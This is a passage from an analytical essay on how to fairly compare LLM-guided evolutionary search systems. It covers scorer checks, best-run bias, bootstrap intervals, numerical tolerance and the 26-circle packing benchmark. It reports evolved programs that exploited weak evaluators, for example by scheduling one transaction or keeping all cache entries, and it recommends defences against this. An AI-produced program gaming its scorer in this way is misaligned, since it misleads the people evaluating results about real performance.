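| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | About 200 | About 255 of 300 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scored about four times as high as any earlier result by scheduling one transaction per workload and skipping the other 99. A fourfold jump is suspicious. OpenEvolve's omission is harder to detect. Its program completed two workloads and dropped about 45 transactions from the third, so its 13% lead over EvoX looks like ordinary progress.

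EvoX's program came last, but it was the only one that did the whole task. This doesn't show that EvoX is the best strategy, because the paper doesn't give the other two strategies' best complete schedules.

Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs used the exploit, so a team that had made one of those runs would have had a 5% chance of seeing it, and a team that had made three about 15%. Oved and colleagues see this as another reason to make many runs, since they test the benchmark as well as the methods. But more runs help test the benchmark only if somebody inspects the winning programs.

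A larger search is also more likely to find a candidate that exploits a flaw in the scorer. If one candidate in 10,000 does so, a search with 150 candidates has a 1.5% chance of finding one, and a search with 50,000 has a 99% chance. An evolutionary search makes the problem worse because the high score makes that program a likely parent for later ones.

A very similar omission affected *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). The evolved programs had to choose which parts of a language model's stored context to keep when memory was short. One high-scoring program kept everything, and the evaluator never checked how much it kept. The researchers found the problem by looking at what the program returned, then discarded that program and reported an earlier one.

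### Checking winners before ranking

Counting the items in the output would have easily caught both flaws. It is good practice to write a second checker, independently of the evaluator, that tests everything the task requires: every item is present, none appears twice, and no limit is exceeded. If there is a proven bound, the checker can also reject any score beyond it.

Testing programs on new inputs reveals which ones have memorized answers. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the evaluator generates inputs for its optimization tasks only at grading time. It uses different inputs for the correctness and speed tests, so a program can't store its outputs from one test and reuse them in the other. To prevent tampering, the evaluator rebuilds each program from its source code and runs it without permission to change the reward.

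Somebody should also read the winning code. If there are too many candidates for people to read, another AI agent can review them first. The search system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a separate agent inspect each candidate that passes evaluation, and doesn't let suspected exploits be used as parents for new candidates. This kind of agent can make mistakes, and its calls add to the budget.

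Preventing exploits of the scorer, if it works, takes less work than finding them afterwards. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite a whole file than when it could edit only parts of it. But tighter limits on editing may rule out good solutions, so all methods in a comparison need the same limits.

The checks should cover every method's winner, not only those with suspiciously high scores. If a winner fails, the team can correct the evaluator and rescore all the logged candidates. Rescoring may still be unfair to a run that found the flaw early, because it spent the rest of its budget improving an invalid program. It is better to repeat that run with the corrected evaluator.

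### The best run or a typical run

Even when the scores are valid, summarizing each method by its best run favours the method with more runs, just as comparing single tries favours the method with more tries. If two methods are identical, and one gets 20 runs and the other five, the best run will come from the first method 80% of the time.

Researchers in evolutionary computation have argued for years about whether to compare methods by their best results. Eiben and Jelasity proposed doing so in 2002 because users often care about the best solution from several runs, not the average. Birattari and Dorigo (2007) rejected the main argument for this in *How to assess and report the performance of a stochastic algorithm*. According to *Probability and Certainty in the Performance of Evolutionary and Swarm Optimization Algorithms* (2022), they objected that another researcher can't reproduce a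 best result. They agreed, however, that a user may sensibly run an algorithm many times and keep the best solution.

The expected best of a fixed number of runs addresses both sides' valid concerns, because it measures what the user can expect to get and other teams can estimate it from their own runs. The 2022 paper recommends quantiles instead, such as the score that the best quarter of runs reach. Someone who makes ten runs has a 94% chance of reaching that score at least once. Quantiles are also less sensitive than the maximum to a single extraordinary run.

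A run that set a record still belongs in the paper, but as a discovery, with the number of runs beside it.

### How many runs a claim needs

A simple way to show the uncertainty is the bootstrap, applied here to the difference between two methods:

1. Draw as many runs from method A's log as it contains, allowing repeats, and do the same for B.
2. Compute the difference between the two averages.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

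Suppose method A averages 2.61 and method B averages 2.60 over ten runs each, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for both. The confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −0.007 to 0.027, so the data are compatible with a small lead for B. With the same averages and spread, excluding zero would take about 30 runs of each method.

The bootstrap works reasonably well for averages and medians, but not for the best score. It also understates the uncertainty when there are few runs. Measured by the square root of its average variance estimate, the standard error of an average is about 18% too small with three runs per method and about 5% too small with ten.

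Comparing methods by success counts takes more runs than most people expect. Hansen and colleagues warn that 4 successes in 15 runs is not significantly different from 0 in 15 at the 5% level. If two methods are equally good and 4 of their 30 runs succeed, there is a 10% chance that all 4 successes come from the same method. With 5 successes, the chance falls to 4%.

When one method has a finite average runtime and the other's is undefined, the difference may therefore look enormous but could easily be luck.

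If two methods were equally good and three of their six runs succeeded, all three successes would come from the same method 10% of the time. That is the most extreme result possible with three runs per method, so by this test three runs each, about the most that studies in this field usually do, cannot show a significant difference in success rates. Four runs each can, but only if one method always succeeds and the other always fails.

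### Differences in the fifth digit

On some tasks, the scores of good methods differ only in the fifth or sixth digit. Rounding errors can cause such differences, and so can small rule violations that the evaluator tolerates.

Gideoni and colleagues count two scores as equal if they differ by no more than about one part in 100,000, the default tolerance in NumPy, a numerical library for Python. On the problem of placing 16 points in a plane, for example, AlphaEvolve's 12.88926 and the baselines' 12.88923 count as a tie.

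A default tolerance doesn't suit every purpose. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, AlphaEvolve lowered the best-known bound from 0.380927 to 0.380924. Under NumPy's default tolerance, these printed values count as equal, but if the new bound is correct, it is a real mathematical improvement.

An improvement of any size counts as a record if exact or high-precision arithmetic confirms it, but a tiny improvement is usually very weak evidence that one method is better than another. Hansen and colleagues make this point about runs that end extremely close to the optimum, where a lower final value may only mean that the algorithm had no sensible rule for stopping.

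A team should therefore set the tolerance before the runs. It should be at least as large as the evaluator's numerical error and the rounding in any published scores the team uses. If users only care about gains above some larger amount, that amount is a better choice.

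## One problem at many budgets: packing 26 circles in a square

Many developers of LLM-driven search have published a score, the sum of the radii, for the 26-circle task. Having so many results for one problem lets us check how much we can learn about the methods from their scores.

A person can get close to the best known total by hand. A 5 × 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1 exactly fits the square, and the radii sum to 2.5. A 26th circle with radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1) fits in the gap between any four of them, which brings the total to 2.5414. The best packing before AlphaEvolve scored 2.634, and the best ones now score about 2.63598. For 26 circles, the area argument used earlier for 32 gives an upper limit of √(26/π), or 2.877, so a better packing may exist.

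### Published scores and budgets

In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) claim one of the newer records. Their system runs an OpenEvolve-style search with a small open model, which it trains during the search. The table compares their result with others for 26 circles. The results at $20 and the 300-step OpenEvolve result come from Gideoni and colleagues, and those with 40 runs come from Oved and colleagues. Dashes mark missing figures.

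| Result | Best score | Candidates per run | Runs | Cost per run | Hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ShinkaEvolve, developers' run | 2.63598 | 150 | – | About $12 | – |
| ShinkaEvolve at $20 | 2.63598 | 500–800 | 1 | $20 | About 10 |
| Sequential sampling at $20 | 2.63590 | At most 1,200 | 1 | $20 | 1–3 |
| Independent sampling at $20 | 2.632 | At most 2,000 | 1 | $20 | 1–3 |
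| CodeEvolve, Qwen | 2.63598 | Up to 2,500 | At least 3 | $6.20 | 6.4 |
| CodeEvolve, Gemini | 2.63597 | – | – | $34.50 | 6.1 |
| ThetaEvolve | 2.63598 | 33,280 | 3 | – | – |
| EvoX | 2.6360 | 200 | 40 | – | – |
| AdaEvolve | 2.6358 | 200 | 40 | – | – |
| OpenEvolve, 40 runs | 2.6234 | 200 | 40 | – | – |
| OpenEvolve, 300 steps | 2.541 | 300 | – | – | – |
| OpenEvolve, announcement | 2.634 | More than 100 | – | – | – |

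The table has no global solver, because the 2.93957 that Berthold and colleagues' solvers reached is for 32 circles.

The searches also began with different models and different amounts of help:

| Result | Model | Prompt | Starting program |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | – | – |
| ShinkaEvolve, developers' run | Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini | States the score to beat, suggests layouts and optimizers | Includes a function that estimates radii |
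| The three $20 results | Gemini 2.5 | Minimal, with code that checks validity | Uninformative for ShinkaEvolve, none for the samplers |
| CodeEvolve | Qwen3-Coder-30B or Gemini 2.5 | States the score to beat, gives formulas, lists optimization packages | 26 circles of radius zero |
| ThetaEvolve | A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters | Close to OpenEvolve's | Scores 0.96 |
| The 40-run results | GPT-5 mini | – | – |
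| OpenEvolve, 300 steps | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini | Minimal | Uninformative |

*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reprints a prompt for OpenEvolve on this task, and *SeaEvo* (2026) uses almost the same text. The prompt includes AlphaEvolve's score, some hints about hexagonal patterns, and an instruction to write a program that puts each circle in a specific position, "rather than an iterative search algorithm".

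That instruction steers the model away from the methods the best programs use. According to Lange and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve's winning program starts from a spiral layout and improves it with gradient-based refinement and simulated annealing. The best program printed in *CodeEvolve* slightly disturbs a hexagonal layout, runs two standard numerical optimizers on it, and repeats this from up to ten starting points. OpenEvolve's developer reached 2.634 only after rewriting the instructions to suggest optimization. A low score with the original prompt may therefore be due to the prompt rather than the search method.

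### What the constraint tolerance can explain

Evaluators differ in how much overlap they accept. Wang and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's evaluator allows none, ShinkaEvolve's allows violations of up to 0.0000001, and OpenEvolve's allows up to 0.000001. ThetaEvolve uses OpenEvolve's limit.

Shrinking every radius by the allowed violation makes the packing strictly valid and lowers the sum of the radii by 26 times that amount. The tolerance can therefore add at most 0.0000026 to ShinkaEvolve's score and 0.000026 to a score from OpenEvolve's evaluator.

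ShinkaEvolve and ThetaEvolve both beat AlphaEvolve by about 0.00012. That is more than four times the larger of these limits, so the tolerance doesn't explain their lead. The packings also look different, since AlphaEvolve's is symmetric, while ThetaEvolve's is asymmetric and close to ShinkaEvolve's.

The tolerance does matter for the claim that ThetaEvolve beat ShinkaEvolve. The ThetaEvolve paper's main comparison gives 2.63598308 for ThetaEvolve and 2.63598283 for ShinkaEvolve. But the appendix gives ShinkaEvolve's score as 2.635983283, with an extra 3 in the middle. If the appendix is right, ShinkaEvolve's reported score is higher than ThetaEvolve's by 0.0000002.

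ShinkaEvolve's tolerance could raise its score by about thirteen times that difference. ThetaEvolve's 2.63598308 seems to be a zero-tolerance score, since its evaluator gave 2.6359857 before the team shrank the circles. The fair comparison is therefore with the zero-tolerance score that ShinkaEvolve also reports. Even then, if the two systems found nearly the same packing, their scores would differ only because one refined it more precisely.

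### Which results share a budget

AlphaEvolve's score can't be matched with any other, but four groups of results share a budget in at least one unit.

The three $20 results also share a minimal prompt and a model family. ShinkaEvolve finished 0.00008 ahead of sequential sampling, but in a single run. In the prompt experiment, only one of its three runs with this prompt reached 2.63598. Sequential sampling also reached that score when Gideoni and colleagues let it go beyond $20, so these results don't show which method is better.

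Independent sampling was behind by about 0.004. But with ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt, independent sampling scored 2.626 and sequential sampling scored 2.621, so even the order of the two baselines depends on the prompt or on luck.

*CodeEvolve* includes a comparison with the same model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and matched evaluation budgets. Each system had three runs:

| System | Average score | Best score |
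|---|---|---|
| CodeEvolve | 2.63576 | 2.63598 |
| OpenEvolve | 2.54962 | 2.62450 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 2.47568 | 2.61551 |

CodeEvolve's average is higher than either rival's best score, which is good evidence that it was better with this model and these settings. However, CodeEvolve's developers chose the settings, which were similar for all three systems and included a limit of 60 seconds per candidate. According to Wang and colleagues, ShinkaEvolve's record program takes about 75 seconds to find its packing, so on similar hardware it would have timed out in this comparison.

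The 40-run results all use the same model and number of steps. EvoX and AdaEvolve are practically tied, averaging 2.6141 and 2.6137 per run. OpenEvolve averaged 2.5472 and was still behind after 40 runs.

The last group compares ThetaEvolve with and without training. After 33,280 programs per run, the average was 2.63598 with training and 2.63542 without. With 54% more programs, the untrained version closed about 95% of the gap. Training is worthwhile on this task only if it increases the compute for a run by less than roughly half.

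### OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve trade places

Several comparisons include both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Two of the pairs below come from Wizwand's *Mathematical Optimization on Circle Packing Square n=26* (2026), a leaderboard page that lists scores without budgets. The page is a second-hand source and carelessly compiled, since it displays the lowest score as the best.

| Comparison | Model | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
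|---|---|---|---|
| Gideoni and colleagues, best score | Different models | 2.541 | 2.636 |
| *CodeEvolve*, average | Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2.550 | 2.476 |
| Wizwand, average | GPT-5 | 2.531 | 2.464 |
| Wizwand, average | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.541 | 2.622 |

ShinkaEvolve leads with the Gemini models and OpenEvolve leads with the other two. This might not be a real pattern, since there are so few runs and half the rows have unknown budgets. But any one of these rows, reported alone, could look like a clear win for one optimizer.

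OpenEvolve's best score is 2.541 with each of three different models or sets of models, and on Wizwand that is also ShinkaEvolve's best score with GPT-5. To three decimals, 2.541 is the sum of the radii for the 5 × 5 grid with one small circle added. These searches probably ended at that arrangement, which a person could have written down in a few minutes.

Gideoni and colleagues report that ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all reached 2.514 when no circle could have a radius above 0.1. The grid obeys that limit and scores 2.541, so the reported figure probably has its last two digits swapped, though all three methods may have missed the grid.

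### The claims of efficiency

Lange and colleagues say that ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 samples, "orders of magnitude fewer" than earlier systems. The figure of 150 comes from one successful run. The evidence for the comparison is weaker, because AlphaEvolve's developers say only that thousands of samples suffice in general. If AlphaEvolve used 3,000, for example, it used 20 times as many as ShinkaEvolve.

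ShinkaEvolve's run also had the expert prompt and six strong models. The three successful repeats with that prompt support the claim that the full setup works reliably, but not that it needs only 150 samples each time. ShinkaEvolve did much worse with the minimal prompt or with Qwen, so the figure of 150 is poor evidence that its search procedure is more efficient than others.

*CodeEvolve* claims that its search with Qwen beat AlphaEvolve's score at roughly a tenth of the cost of a search with Gemini. These are the budgets at which different searches passed 2.63586:

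| Search | Candidates or model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, developers' run | At most 150 candidates | At most about $12 |
| CodeEvolve, Gemini | About 400 calls | About $35 |
| CodeEvolve, Qwen | About 900 calls | About $6 |

For 26 circles, Qwen was between five and six times cheaper than Gemini, not ten, and needed more than twice as many calls. ShinkaEvolve used the fewest candidates in the table and CodeEvolve with Qwen cost the least, so both teams can truthfully call their system efficient. However, all three rows describe selected runs.

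ThetaEvolve instead claims that a small open model can beat a score that AlphaEvolve reached with much larger ones. This claim holds, because the tolerance can't explain the difference in scores. But each run generated over 33,000 programs, so the result isn't evidence of sample efficiency.

### Ranking systems that agree to four digits

AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, CodeEvolve, ThetaEvolve, EvoX, AdaEvolve and sequential sampling all have best scores that round to 2.636. At the top of the table, the final score mostly shows whether a search found the asymmetric packing, and most of these systems have found it at some budget.

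The same thing has happened with 32 circles. CodeEvolve matched the solvers' score of 2.93957 with five different models, although one needed 50 extra rounds. If another system reaches this value, the score won't show whether it is better than the rest.

Systems can still score differently on this task when the model is weak or the budget is small. Wang and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Its average score was 1.10 after 512 programs and 2.13 after 307,200, so 600 times the budget almost doubled the score but left it far below that of the simple grid. With the same model, ThetaEvolve averaged 2.10 without training and 2.35 with training.

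The paper gives conflicting budgets for that last figure, 102,400 programs (200 steps) in one part and 307,200 in another. If the smaller number is right, training reached a higher score with a third of the programs.

The systems differed more clearly in elapsed time. For 204,800 programs on the same four GPUs, OpenEvolve took 63.6 hours and ThetaEvolve without training took 5.4 hours. ThetaEvolve was faster because it sends its requests to the model in batches.

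The answer is public, which is a growing problem. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that searches the web while it works on a task. One of its queries was for a complete list of circle centers and radii with a sum of about 2.635977, so that the next program could use the solution directly. That may be sensible research, but the resulting score doesn't measure search ability. The packings may also be in newer models' training data. A new comparison would be safer with an unusual number of circles or a rectangle with unusual proportions, keeping 26 circles as a check that the software works.

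### A fixed target of 2.63

We can also compare runs by whether they reached 2.63 instead of by their final scores. For some results, the published average and best scores are enough to tell. CodeEvolve's three Qwen runs averaged 2.63576 and the best scored 2.63598, so the worst can't have been below 2.6353, and all three passed the target. The same reasoning works for ThetaEvolve.

| Method | Runs that reached 2.63 |
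|---|---|
| CodeEvolve, Qwen | 3 of 3 |
| OpenEvolve, Qwen | 0 of 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve, Qwen | 0 of 3 |
| ThetaEvolve, with training | 3 of 3 |
| ThetaEvolve, without training | 3 of 3 |
| EvoX, GPT-5 mini | Between 1 and 39 of 40 |
| AdaEvolve, GPT-5 mini | Between 1 and 39 of 40 |
| OpenEvolve, GPT-5 mini | 0 of 40 |
| Each of the three methods at $20 | 1 of 1 |

OpenEvolve's best score with GPT-5 mini is only 0.5% below EvoX's. But none of OpenEvolve's 8,000 candidates across forty runs reached a target of 2.63, while EvoX reached it at least once.

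The range for EvoX is so wide because its published average of 2.6141 and maximum of 2.6360 are compatible with almost any number of successful runs. If one run succeeded, the average runtime is close to 8,000 steps. If 39 did, it is at most about 205 steps. That difference would matter a great deal to an engineer choosing a tool.

The $20 comparison might reverse. Independent sampling has the lowest final score of the three methods, but it also passed 2.63. Since ShinkaEvolve starts slowly, independent sampling may have passed that score sooner and for less money.

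*CodeEvolve* reports results for a simplified version of its system without the special operators. This version matched the full version's score on 26 circles, so the two would tie in a table of final scores, but it needed more than twice as many evaluations.

Three targets would cover the range better than one: 2.5415 for beating the grid, 2.63, and 2.63595 for finding the asymmetric packing. The gaps between them are far larger than any difference the tolerance can produce, and AlphaEvolve's packing would fall short of 2.63595 even with OpenEvolve's tolerance.

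To calculate average runtimes, we need each run's candidate count, cost and elapsed time when it first passed each target, or its final totals if it never did. Much of this data probably exists already. Oved and colleagues logged every step of their 120 circle-packing runs, and CodeEvolve's developers say their project repository contains the data for all three systems in their comparison. Anyone with those logs could rescore the packings with zero tolerance and fill in the missing runtimes without new model calls.

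A classical baseline would need new runs, but they would be cheap. CodeEvolve's winning program is essentially a local search with restarts, so the obvious test is to give such a program the whole budget from the start. CodeEvolve spent $6.20, which would buy 124 processor-hours at 5 cents each. AlphaEvolve's row will stay empty unless Google DeepMind publishes its log.
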